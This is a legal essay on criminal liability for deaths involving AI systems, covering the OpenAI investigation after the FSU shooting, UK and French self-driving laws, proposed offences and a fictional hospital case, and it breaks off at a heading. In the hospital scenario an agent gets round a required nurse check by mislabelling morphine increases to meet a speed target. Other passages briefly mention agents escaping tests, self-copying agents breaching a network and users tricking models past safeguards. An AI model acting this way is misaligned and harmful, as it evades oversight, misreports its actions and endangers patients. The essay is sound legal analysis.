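| Policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves | Whether OpenAI expected chats like these, and what staff were supposed to do about them |
| Policies on cooperating with police and reporting crimes | Whether somebody should have reported Ikner |
| Every version of a policy that changed, with dates | Whether OpenAI had weakened a safeguard before the shooting |
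| Charts of executives, department heads and senior managers on three dates | Who was in charge when OpenAI made each decision |
| Lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on the same dates | Possible witnesses and defendants |
| Public statements about the shooting | Whether OpenAI's public account matches its records |

The policies run from March 2024 to April 2026. The last of the three dates, in April 2025, is the day of the shooting. According to News From The States, Uthmeier wanted to know what rules OpenAI had for reporting red flags while Ikner was using ChatGPT. The company now says it notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If it had the same rule in April 2025, prosecutors could ask why nobody applied it, but OpenAI could cite the rule as evidence that it was trying to prevent violence.

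Ramsden and Loring (2026), writing for a law firm, see the subpoena as a search for three things: awareness of a risk inside OpenAI, design choices made despite it, and public statements that did not match what the company knew. The published list would do little to help prosecutors prove the first, because it includes no emails, test results or risk assessments, which would be the best evidence of what anyone knew. Investigators could use an organisation chart to decide whom to question, but it would not show what those people had read.

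Uthmeier said his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Of these, only knowledge comes close to establishing complicity, and prosecutors would still have to prove an intention to help. The question of what someone should have done concerns negligence.

### Would negligence be easier to prove?

Legal experts interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought the most plausible charges were recklessness or negligence. Such charges are often misdemeanours, but in Florida a killing by "culpable negligence" is manslaughter, a felony. One of the experts, the law professor Matthew Tokson, said a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that OpenAI recognised the risks but did not take them seriously enough.

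Joshi alleges that OpenAI received internal warnings in 2024 that one of its models was sycophantic and manipulative, and released it anyway. If true, this shows carelessness about users' welfare, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew the model would help a user commit murder.

A charge of causing the deaths through its own negligence would also let OpenAI argue that Ikner's free choice to kill broke the chain of causation. In England, that argument would probably succeed under *Kennedy*. The killer's free choice is no defence to complicity, because a helper's guilt depends on somebody else having chosen to commit the crime.

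American courts are less strict. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son murdered four students at his school. An appeals court had let the case go to trial because a jury could find the attack reasonably foreseeable. The father had bought the gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown both parents a violent drawing by their son. No OpenAI employee is known to have seen a comparable warning. The company could predict that some users would be violent, but probably not that Ikner would be.

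### Public facts and free speech

In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, its main argument is that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, which matters for product liability but not for homicide.

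The argument about factual information would help OpenAI in a criminal trial, but it would not be decisive. Someone who looks up a victim's address for a killer is an accomplice if he wants the killing to happen, even if the address is in the phone book. Still, people who give the same ordinary facts to everybody rarely mean to help a murderer, so if ChatGPT did only that, it is good evidence that OpenAI lacked intent. The argument is weaker for answers that ChatGPT tailored to Ikner's circumstances.

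The civil suits are easier to win than a prosecution would be. The claimants only have to show that their case is more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A negligence claim also doesn't require any intention to help the shooter. A court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimants' factual allegations are true, so if OpenAI lost the motion, that would be little evidence of its criminal guilt. But a ruling that OpenAI owed the victims no duty of care could make a prosecution for negligence much harder.

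OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. The maker of another chatbot, Character.AI, made this argument in a civil suit over a teenager's suicide, citing earlier cases about an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons, according to Courthouse News. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit on that ground (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the question remains open.

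Even if the output is speech, free speech protection probably depends on intent. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had used. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. To convict OpenAI of complicity, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant to help Ikner, and that proof would probably also defeat a free speech defense.

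Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law can block state prosecutions as well as civil suits. She argues that it does not apply because OpenAI helps create ChatGPT's answers. That seems the better reading, at least for text the model composed itself.

### Where the investigation stands

Florida has since widened the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026. The state says ChatGPT advised the accused man on matters such as disposing of bodies. Such help normally makes someone a party to murder only if they gave or promised it before the killing was over.

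On 1 June Uthmeier's office filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman for deceptive trade practices and creating a public nuisance. The office alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", but a civil suit cannot lead to a conviction. In September he asked for an injunction in the same case (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). He also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough.

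Ikner's trial has moved from October 2026 to June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). Prosecutors can charge a helper before a verdict, since they only need to prove that somebody committed the crime. But the trial could show how much Ikner relied on ChatGPT's answers. What the public now knows about that reliance comes mainly from people suing OpenAI.

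### When the agent does the killing

Complicity is much less useful to prosecutors when an AI agent carries out the lethal act itself. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to deal with a backlog of maintenance complaints, and it switches off a fire alarm that keeps sounding by mistake. A tenant then dies in a fire. Nobody asked the agent to disable the alarm, and software cannot commit a crime, so there is no guilty principal for the developer to have helped. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer, the landlord or somebody else was guilty through their own conduct, most likely negligence. An intervening killer like Ikner would at least not complicate the case.

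If a user orders an agent to kill someone and it does, the user is the murderer and the developer is in a position like OpenAI's. Even if the agent bought the gun and tracked the victim, which is far more help than ChatGPT allegedly gave Ikner, that would not prove that anyone at the developer wanted the victim dead. Prosecutors would have a better case for recklessness if the developer's own tests had shown the agent carrying out similar orders and a manager had released it anyway.

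## Offences written for autonomous systems, in force and proposed

Britain and France have passed criminal laws for self-driving vehicles, and several people have proposed new offences for AI systems in general. The British law mainly punishes companies that hide safety problems from the government, but its main offences are not yet in force. The French law can make a manufacturer guilty of homicide if prosecutors prove it was at fault. None of the general proposals has become law, so a death involving an AI agent other than a self-driving vehicle still falls under ordinary criminal law.

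### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified on the night of the crash, because Vasquez's job was to watch the road. Ministers must first publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

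Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. If nobody on board can take control, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with any problems. A public register will name the self-driving entity for each authorisation, so investigators will know from the start which company is responsible for the driving.

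Under the Act, an authorised car commits a traffic infraction if it does something, such as running a red light, that would be an offence if a human driver did it. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary driver's state of mind. After an infraction, the government can order the self-driving entity to fix the problem, make it compensate other road users, impose a financial penalty or withdraw the authorisation. It cannot use the first three against the entity if the operator's failings wholly caused the infraction.

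These sanctions are civil, so the company would not get a criminal record even if the car had killed someone. The Act does not make it an offence for a company that had permission to run the car to cause death by bad automated driving. Prosecutors would have to charge the company with corporate manslaughter or an offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

The Act punishes anyone who bypasses the licensing system much more severely. It will be an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Prosecutors will not have to show that the defendant was careless about how the car drove. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected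 to know, that the car was travelling without a driver or without the required permission. Parliament could copy this offence for other AI agents, but it would first have to decide which agents need a licence.

### When the person in the driving seat is immune

Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how it drives, but remains liable for offences that concern their own condition or qualifications, such as drink-driving.

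The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and they have not done so by the end of a set period. The government must set rules aimed at making the signal noticeable, giving the user enough time to prepare, and ensuring that the car can deal with the situation safely if nobody responds. If the user ignores the signal and the car then fails to deal with the situation safely as the rules require, the user keeps the immunity for any offence that results. The immunity also does not cover a user who deliberately interferes with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it is not authorised to.

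The Act also protects a user who takes over too late to prevent a crash. They are not guilty of an offence that results from something the car did earlier, unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A user who grabs the wheel half a second before impact should therefore avoid conviction. Under the ordinary law, that user would have to rely on arguments about causation and negligence, as the plant operator in the earlier example would.

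### Hiding a danger from the government

The Act's main criminal offences for companies concern information. A self-driving entity, a licensed operator or a company applying for either role commits an offence under section 24 if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

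Section 25 creates a more serious offence, with a maximum of 14 years in prison or an unlimited fine. Prosecutors must prove that

- the company committed the section 24 offence,
- the correct information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident,
- an incident of that kind happened while the car was driving itself, and
- somebody died or suffered serious injury as a result.

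A company's engineers might find that its cars often fail to recognise people pushing bicycles at night. Their report never reaches the staff who apply for authorisation, and the application describes the cars as reliable at detecting pedestrians. A year later, one of the cars kills a man pushing a bicycle. The company could be convicted even if no employee knew about both the fault and the application. As a defence, it would have to prove that it had been properly diligent, or that the false information no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the crash, perhaps because it had since told the government the truth.

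American prosecutors had no offence like section 25 to link Boeing's deception of its regulator to the 737 MAX deaths. Section 25 links such a deception to a death without requiring proof that the regulator would have grounded the vehicle if it had known the truth.

Individuals can also be guilty. The government can require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information. If the company gives false information, that person also commits the section 24 offence unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager is guilty if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it. Both also seem to be exposed to section 25, since it applies to any "person" who has committed the basic offence, and its prison sentence would be of little use if only companies could be convicted. A nominee has to agree to the role, but the Act does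 not say how senior they must be. A company could choose someone with little power to make engineers disclose a fault, who would then take the blame much as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

A transport minister called these obligations a "duty of candour" when asked whether criminal law deals adequately with deaths caused by self-driving vehicles, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. The offences are limited to candour, so a company that honestly reports a danger but is then careless about fixing it commits no offence under section 24 or 25. A company that never tests for a fault may also have nothing to withhold, unless the rules require the test. Ministers could mostly close this second gap by making suitable tests a condition of authorisation.

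### Which parts are in force

The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to June 2026, lists the authorisation scheme, the information offences and the offence of unlicensed driverless use as not yet in force. The user-in-charge's immunity was also not yet in force. The full Act should come into force from late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026).

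A few parts are in force. Since 1 January 2026, the older offences of tampering with a vehicle and supplying unsuitable vehicle parts have covered software. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology law, lists the rules on permits for automated passenger services as in force from 15 May 2026. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as self-driving begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. If a driverless taxi killed someone during a British pilot scheme in December 2026, prosecutors would therefore rely mainly on older law.

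### France: the manufacturer can be guilty of homicide

France changed its Highway Code in 2021 so that the driver is not criminally liable for offences that result from the vehicle's manoeuvres while an automated system is driving under its approved conditions of use. The driver must stay ready to take over when the system signals them to, and becomes liable again if they have not responded by the end of the transition period.

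While the system is driving the car, the manufacturer or its authorised representative is criminally liable for involuntary homicide and involuntary injury, but only if prosecutors prove fault and causation under the ordinary French rules.

Under the French rule, a company that designed its braking system carelessly could be convicted of homicide even if it told the government everything. Sections 24 and 25 of the British Act do not cover that conduct. Their offences are formally about information, and they apply to a company that withheld a test result even if prosecutors cannot prove that its engineering was negligent.

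The rule in the French Highway Code applies to the manufacturer, which may have had nothing to do with the fault if another company wrote the driving software. Uber's test car, for example, was a Volvo, but Uber had written the software that failed to recognise Herzberg. The British Act requires the companies to settle in advance which of them is responsible. No court appears to have convicted a manufacturer over a death under the French rule yet.

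### Treating a company's AI like an employee

Both countries could write these rules because cars already need official approval. Since most AI agents don't need approval, proposals that cover AI in general have to work without a licensing system.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes extending respondeat superior, the American rule that makes a company criminally liable for its employees' crimes, to cover AI. In Slabe's summary, an AI's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. Prosecutors would then have to prove an ordinary crime, including its mens rea, which courts would infer from patterns of harmful behaviour. If an AI-driven forklift in a warehouse killed someone after repeatedly driving at people and ignoring commands to stop, the company might be guilty of reckless homicide even if no employee had read the logs.

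The company would have no defence based on good safeguards, because respondeat superior does not allow one for the acts of human employees either. Slabe's main objections are that this ignores how careful the company was, and that prosecutors may struggle to prove a pattern because investigating an AI system is complex and expensive.

The second objection may be too pessimistic. Investigators with access to a model could run it through thousands of simulated shifts and count how often it drove at someone, which they could not do with an employee. The harder problem is that a high count would show only that the agent was dangerous. If the company had tested the agent properly and could not have known of the danger, a court would be convicting the company of recklessness that neither it nor anyone in it had shown.

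### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposal for a new offence starts from the UK's failure-to-prevent offences, which cover bribery, tax evasion and fraud. For the fraud offence, created by a 2023 Act, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. As it stands, the offence does not work for AI, because someone must first commit fraud, and software cannot be guilty of it.

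Slabe would therefore replace the underlying crime with harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, and
- the defendant developed and deployed the system.

The prosecution would not have to prove that the AI knew or intended anything. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Deployment would include internal use, so a developer could be guilty if an agent escaped from a test and killed someone, as could have happened after the Hugging Face break-in.

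Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". He admits that offences like this rarely lead to convictions, and says the purpose is to change how companies treat risk. He shows that the idea has precedent in American law by citing two Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, that upheld convictions of senior officers who had not personally committed the wrongdoing. An officer could avoid conviction by showing that they had been powerless to prevent it. He also cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 after failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

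The draft offence, though, applies only to a defendant who both developed and deployed the system. It would not cover a warehouse firm that bought an agent and then muted its alarms, even if the firm was far more to blame than the developer. Changing "and" to "or" would close this gap, but small businesses would then have to prove in court that they had used someone else's product carefully.

### Strict liability for some risks

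Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, is mainly worried about agents that hire people online to do physical jobs. Each worker might do something harmless, such as buying fertiliser or renting storage space, without knowing that the jobs are parts of an attack. Krook considers five scenarios with four possible defendants in each: the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker. By his count, one of these 20 defendants is clearly guilty, ten might be, and nine would not be.

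That count overstates the problem for deaths. The AI itself accounts for five of the nine. In the main scenario, where an agent breaks the law by itself, Krook concludes that the user is not liable because they lacked intent, but gross negligence manslaughter does not require intent.

To fill the gap, Krook proposes several new forms of liability:

- Developers would be strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of intention or negligence, if their agents cause systemic risks to society. The model is the law on chemical manufacturers whose products escape into rivers or the air.
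- Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.
- Anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI's safety guardrails could be guilty of a separate offence, which would require intent.

Krook does not set out a defence of reasonable care for the strict liability offences. He concedes that such a defence might be hard to apply to developers, because users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards despite many years of research. The developers' offence would not cover most of the deaths that prosecutors are likely to see, because it concerns systemic risks, which Krook defines as large-scale harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. The death of one warehouse visitor crushed by an agent would not meet that definition.

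For users, he borrows from Britain's Animals Act 1971, which deals with civil claims, and compares an agent to an animal that escapes its keeper. His version would still depend on whether the user knew the agent was dangerous, so it would be much less strict than its name suggests and fairly close to the reasoning about Marjorie Knoller's dogs.

The proposal for hired workers is the hardest to defend. Suppose a landlord's AI agent pays a man £20 to turn a gas supply back on, without telling him that a boiler in one flat is broken, and a tenant dies. If everyone knows AI agents give unreliable instructions, the man might be guilty under a strict rule even though he had no reason to suspect this job was dangerous. An ordinary negligence offence would let a jury consider what he had been told and whether he should have checked.

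### Florida's proposal

In September 2026, while still investigating OpenAI, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. The penalties would apply to companies with "practical control" over an AI system's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). They could include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of the company's activity in Florida, which would probably worry a large developer much more than a fine.

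The idea of practical control is useful because prosecutors can use it to identify the company that could have changed the system, rather than whoever was nearest to the death. But it does not define what makes that company guilty. The law would add little to the existing rules on complicity if prosecutors also had to prove that somebody at the company wanted to help the criminal. Without that requirement, a company could be guilty of abetting a murder that none of its staff knew about. A defence of reasonable precautions would soften that result and bring the Florida plan quite close to Slabe's.

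It is also unclear how well the plan would cover a killing by an agent when no human has committed a crime. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes the plan as applying when chatbots "engage in crimes". A chatbot cannot legally commit a crime without a guilty mind, so the legislature would have to define what conduct counts.

### Is existing law good enough?

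The simplest objection to all these proposals is that prosecutors can already charge negligent companies, and the history of industrial robots supports it. Solaiman (2016), in *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work*, reported that robots had killed at least 26 people in American workplaces over 30 years. He argued that Australia needed a new manslaughter statute because the identification doctrine would block manslaughter convictions of employers. Australia's states and territories have since passed industrial manslaughter laws that apply to workplace deaths generally, and in Britain, Deco-Pak was convicted under the 2007 Act after a robotic arm killed a worker.

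In Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act also gives companies a burden very similar to the one in Slabe's offence. Slabe's offence would mainly add a clearer way to prosecute developers who supply agents online, and a conviction explicitly for the harm.

The case for a new offence is stronger in the United States, which has no general equivalent of section 3 for deaths among the public and where prosecutors usually have to prove that a human is guilty. Negligence law can also protect a company whose competitors are just as careless. Krook points out that English courts normally accept a professional practice if a responsible body of experts supports it and the practice is logically defensible.

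A new crime also has to be defined so that careful companies aren't convicted. Krook defends strict liability as a way to encourage vigilance and deter future offenders. Slabe replies that it would weaken the message of a conviction, because a company that had done everything right could receive one, and that it could discourage useful work. He accepts strict liability in regulatory law, for example when a developer misses a reporting deadline, but thinks criminal law is different. Victims can also receive compensation without a conviction. Slabe is sympathetic to Gabriel Weil's proposal to make developers pay under civil law for the harm their systems do, however careful the developers were.

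Slabe's argument seems right for homicide, where the label carries so much blame. But he is too confident that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". There is no settled standard for how much testing an AI agent needs, so a court might decide what was reasonable only after someone had died. Official guidance on precautions would make the offence fairer, as long as companies could not treat it as a checklist.

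### Who should have to prove what?

The offences in sections 24 and 25 and Slabe's proposal all make the defendant prove part of its case, which somewhat weakens the presumption of innocence. If the evidence about a company's precautions is evenly balanced, the company is convicted, whereas it would be acquitted of an ordinary criminal charge.

Slabe answers that the company holds the evidence. The Court of Appeal accepted similar reasoning for the 1974 Act in *Davies*. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's system caused the harm.

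This answer is more convincing for companies than for individuals. An employee nominated under the 2024 Act could face prison because they could not prove they had been careful enough, possibly after leaving the company and losing access to its records. English courts can interpret a defence so that the defendant only has to raise some evidence for it, and prosecutors must then disprove the defence. The House of Lords did this for a drugs offence in *Lambert* (2001). A court might well do the same for a nominated individual accused under section 25.

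Even a reversed burden would not help prosecutors who could not tell whose AI had caused the death. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. Together with agents from several other companies, the copies break into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and no company admits to running the one that authorised the plan. If a similar group of agents had shut down a patient's medical device, prosecutors might be unable to prove the first element of Slabe's offence.

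Arbel and his co-authors would give groups of agents a legal entity, with a registered human owner and a digital certificate for every action taken in its name. The 2024 Act has a simpler way of tracing responsibility for cars. Each vehicle has a named company, and it must be possible to tell which automated feature was driving at any moment. A similar legal requirement for other agents could start with those that control dangerous equipment, where a missing record would be especially hard to excuse.

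## A worked example: an AI agent causes a death in a hospital

This case is fictional. A private hospital company uses an AI agent to adjust the pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins. The agent runs on another company's model and makes about 900 changes a day across four hospitals. Before it raises a dose of morphine, it is supposed to ask a nurse to confirm how fast the patient is breathing, because too much morphine can stop a person's breathing.

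The hospital company has also set the agent a target of completing 95% of changes within three minutes, which is hard to meet if it has to wait for nurses. After some weeks the agent starts recording dose increases as continuations of existing orders, which need no confirmation. One night it triples the morphine dose of a man recovering from a hip operation. His breathing is already slow, and he dies two hours later.

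Three people each knew part of the danger:

- The nurse on duty had noticed two odd changes earlier in his shift. An antibiotic was running at twice its usual speed, and one patient's chart listed the same bag of fluid twice. He corrected both, assumed a colleague had mistyped, and told nobody.
- An engineer at the developer had a test report on the model. In nine of 2,000 simulated runs with a tight target, it had skipped a confirmation step. The simulation was about ordering supplies for a pharmacy, and the engineer did not know that any customer used the model to set doses. The developer's sales staff did know.
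- Three months earlier, the hospital company's head of operations had ended a review in which pharmacists checked every change before it took effect. She had read that they corrected about one change in 300, but she did not ask how serious the mistakes were. The pharmacists' log showed that six corrections in the past year had stopped doses that could have killed.

Medical experts agree that the overdose killed the man. They also agree that a nurse who checked his breathing would have refused the increase, and that a pharmacist would have stopped it.

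### The likely verdicts

These are predictions about homicide charges only. For the three individuals, they assume English law.

| Defendant | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Not guilty | The odd changes he saw did not suggest a risk of death |
| Engineer | Not guilty | He did not know that the agent set drug doses |
| Head of operations | Probably not guilty | Whether the error rate alone made a risk of death obvious |
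| Hospital company, England | Probably guilty | Whether ending the review without finding out what it caught was a gross breach |
| Hospital company, United States | Probably not guilty | Whether the head of operations is guilty herself |
| Hospital company, France | Probably guilty | Ordinary carelessness by a senior person is enough if it certainly contributed |
| Hospital company, Canada | Could go either way | Whether the head of operations fell far enough below a reasonable standard |
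| Developer, England | Probably not guilty | Its duty to the patient is unclear, and a gross breach is hard to prove |
| Developer, United States | Not guilty | Nobody there was reckless or criminally negligent |
| Developer, France | Could go either way | Whether a warning would certainly have made a difference |
| Developer, Canada | Probably not guilty | No senior officer clearly fell far below a reasonable standard |

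### Can an AI agent break the chain of causation?

Every defendant could argue that the agent caused the death by doing something nobody had told it to do. In England the argument would start from *Kennedy*, in which a drug dealer prepared a syringe for a man who then injected himself. The House of Lords reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so giving them the means to do something does not cause them to do it.

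*Benjamin Luke Field v R* (Court of Appeal, 2026) quotes the main passage, which includes a comparison by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. He says that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause it in the way that putting a kettle on a stove causes the water to boil.

The law should probably treat an AI agent as a tool here, even though it behaves less predictably than most tools. Under the *Kennedy* rule, the first person is not responsible because the second person can be. The Lords recognised exceptions for the young, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, deception and mistake. It would be strange if a computer program's act broke the chain of causation when a child's act does not. Any company could then protect itself from liability by putting an agent between its decisions and the people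 they affect.

The best counterargument is that the rule also protects people from blame for things they do not control, and a hospital may have less control over a capable agent than a dealer has over a customer. But the hospital chose to start the agent and could have switched it off at any time. When someone starts a dangerous process, their poor control over it is usually part of what they did wrong.

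Events that no person chose can also break the chain of causation if they are extraordinary enough. If lightning had struck the pump and tripled the dose, the hospital would have a good defence. An agent that skips a slow step to meet a time limit is much less surprising. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, predicted that algorithms would be more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal than by aiming at it. The hospital company also had two safeguards against wrong doses, so it can hardly say that no one could have imagined one.

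### What counts as an informed choice

If the nurse had pressed the button that started the new dose, the hospital company might blame him instead. He is an adult and a professional, so *Kennedy* could apply, but only if his choice was informed.

In December 2026, the UK Supreme Court considered what "informed" means. Prosecutors had accused Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher who believed the two were in a loving relationship. They said Field gave him strong whisky, intending it to kill him. Farquhar died from the whisky together with a sedative. *R v Field* (2026) lists whether to reconsider *Kennedy* among the issues, and the court declined to do so. The judges unanimously held that a decision to drink is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends the drink to be fatal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over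 causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Field still denies murder and will face a retrial (Rhodes, *Benjamin Field*, 2026).

In the same case, the Court of Appeal had drawn a distinction that is more useful for the hospital example. The court said that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar's decision to drink the whisky would not have been fully informed, because the hidden drug made the whisky much more dangerous. So a person's choice can still be informed when someone hides a purpose from them, but not when someone hides a danger. The Supreme Court's ruling was about a hidden purpose and seems not to affect this distinction.

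The danger was hidden from the nurse, who would have known that the pump contained morphine but not that the agent had skipped the breathing check. His pressing the button should therefore not break the chain of causation. The answer might be different if the screen had displayed a prominent warning that nobody had checked the patient's breathing.

The hospital company also gains little by showing that others contributed, because under English law its own contribution to the death need only be more than minimal. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. Belgian doctors lawfully ended his life at his request 15 months later. The Court of Appeal ruled that the trial judge should have let a jury decide whether the attack caused his death. Critics think this conflicts with *Kennedy*, and the Supreme Court's support for *Kennedy* may have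 weakened *Wallace*. The hospital prosecution would not depend on *Wallace*, though, because nobody made an informed choice to give the overdose.

Canada's Supreme Court has separated two issues that English judges tend to discuss together as "causation". *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026) describes a civil negligence ruling from October 2026. The judges treated whether the defendant's conduct in fact led to the harm as a question about causes. They treated whether the connection is close enough to make the defendant liable as a value judgement. This distinction is helpful for thinking about AI agents, although it does not bind criminal courts. The man would not have died if the hospital company had kept its review. Whether the agent's unexpected behaviour should excuse the company is a question about fairness, which evidence about how the model works cannot settle.

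### What each person could foresee

Probably no one in this case could avoid liability by disputing causation, but all three individuals might avoid it by disputing foreseeability. In *Regina v Zaman* (2017), the Court of Appeal confirmed that gross negligence manslaughter requires at least a foreseeable risk of death.

Under *Rose*, the case of the optometrist and the boy who died, only what the defendant actually knew counts. At Work Partnership's *Legal News* reports that a colleague had already taken images of the boy's eyes that clearly showed the problem, and that the optometrist seems to have looked at different images by mistake, perhaps another patient's. The judges still disregarded what the right images would have shown her. According to *Rose v Regina*, a summary of the case, they assessed the risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach".

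Stern (2017), the barrister who represented the optometrist, quotes the judges' explanation that a different rule would make other professionals guilty of manslaughter for leaving out routine eye or blood tests that happened to matter. That is a real concern, since most such omissions are ordinary mistakes. But Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads the case as requiring that the risk *was* obvious to the defendant, even though the defendant's own negligence may have hidden it. 2 Hare Court (2017), a barristers' chambers, points out that the law is the same for deaths in medical and in health and safety settings, so the engineer and the head of operations could rely on the rule too.

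The nurse is the easiest of the three to acquit. An antibiotic given too fast and a duplicated bag of fluid should have made him suspicious, but a reasonable nurse would not have concluded from them that someone was about to die of a morphine overdose. Prosecutors might still accuse him of breaching an employee's duty to take reasonable care for others, a charge they sometimes bring alongside manslaughter. QEB Hollis Whiteman, another barristers' chambers, describes a police custody nurse who was accused of gross negligence manslaughter and of failing in a general safety duty at work. The hospital nurse could reply that he corrected everything he noticed.

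The engineer knew that the model skipped checks, and a skipped check killed the patient, but he thought the result would be a wrong delivery of supplies. He could have learned the truth by asking the sales staff who was using the model, but under *Rose* the court disregards what he would have learned by asking. Prosecutors would also have to show that he personally owed a duty of care to a patient in another company's hospital.

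The head of operations is the most at risk of conviction. She did not know about the skipped checks or the six near-fatal doses. But the agent made 900 changes a day, and an error rate of one in 300 meant about three mistakes a day in drug treatment. Prosecutors would say that anyone who runs a hospital must realise that some drug mistakes kill. She would say that most corrections could have been trivial, that a nurse still had to confirm any increase in morphine, and that nobody had told her otherwise. A jury could reasonably convict, although an acquittal seems somewhat more likely. If the summary she read had mentioned the six doses, she would have little defence.

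### Is it a crime to release an unpredictable agent?

Nobody foresaw that the agent would record dose increases as continuations. This seems to give every defendant an excuse, and a more unpredictable agent would give them a better one. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by basing the charge on an earlier breach. They would accuse the head of operations of letting the agent control morphine without a pharmacist's review, when nobody knew how it would behave under a tight target.

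People can often realise that something could kill without knowing how it will fail. A ferry captain who knows the bow doors are open can see the danger without working out how the water will move across the deck.

The Supreme Court took a fairly broad view of foresight in July 2026, although for a different crime. Four members of a family had been convicted of causing or allowing serious physical harm to a vulnerable relative. According to Solicitors Journal's *R v Sheikh*, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the act that caused the harm was too different from an earlier injury that the family should have foreseen. The Supreme Court thought this too narrow and restored the convictions. By analogy, a manager who should foresee lethal doses does not also have to foresee how the agent will reach them. The analogy is rough, because the crime in *Sheikh* is statutory and manslaughter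 requires a risk of death.

A manager should not be criminally liable just for being vaguely aware that AI agents sometimes go wrong. Every machine fails occasionally, so under that standard nobody could use one in a hospital without risking conviction. If the hospital company had tested the agent on 100,000 past orders, with the same target, and found no dangerous doses, a later death would look like bad luck or, at most, an ordinary mistake.

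The answer is less clear if the company ran no test at all, since *Rose* seems to protect people who never looked. But there is a good reason to treat the hospital differently. The boy in *Rose* had no symptoms, such as headaches or nausea, so an incomplete eye examination did not look deadly. Hospital managers know that a wrong dose of morphine can kill. A manager who also knows that an agent sets those doses, and that nobody has tested it under the target, does not need test results to see the danger. On this view, the protection *Rose* gives to people who miss a hidden danger does not extend to people who release something they already know to be dangerous and untested. No English court appears to have decided the point.

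### The hospital company

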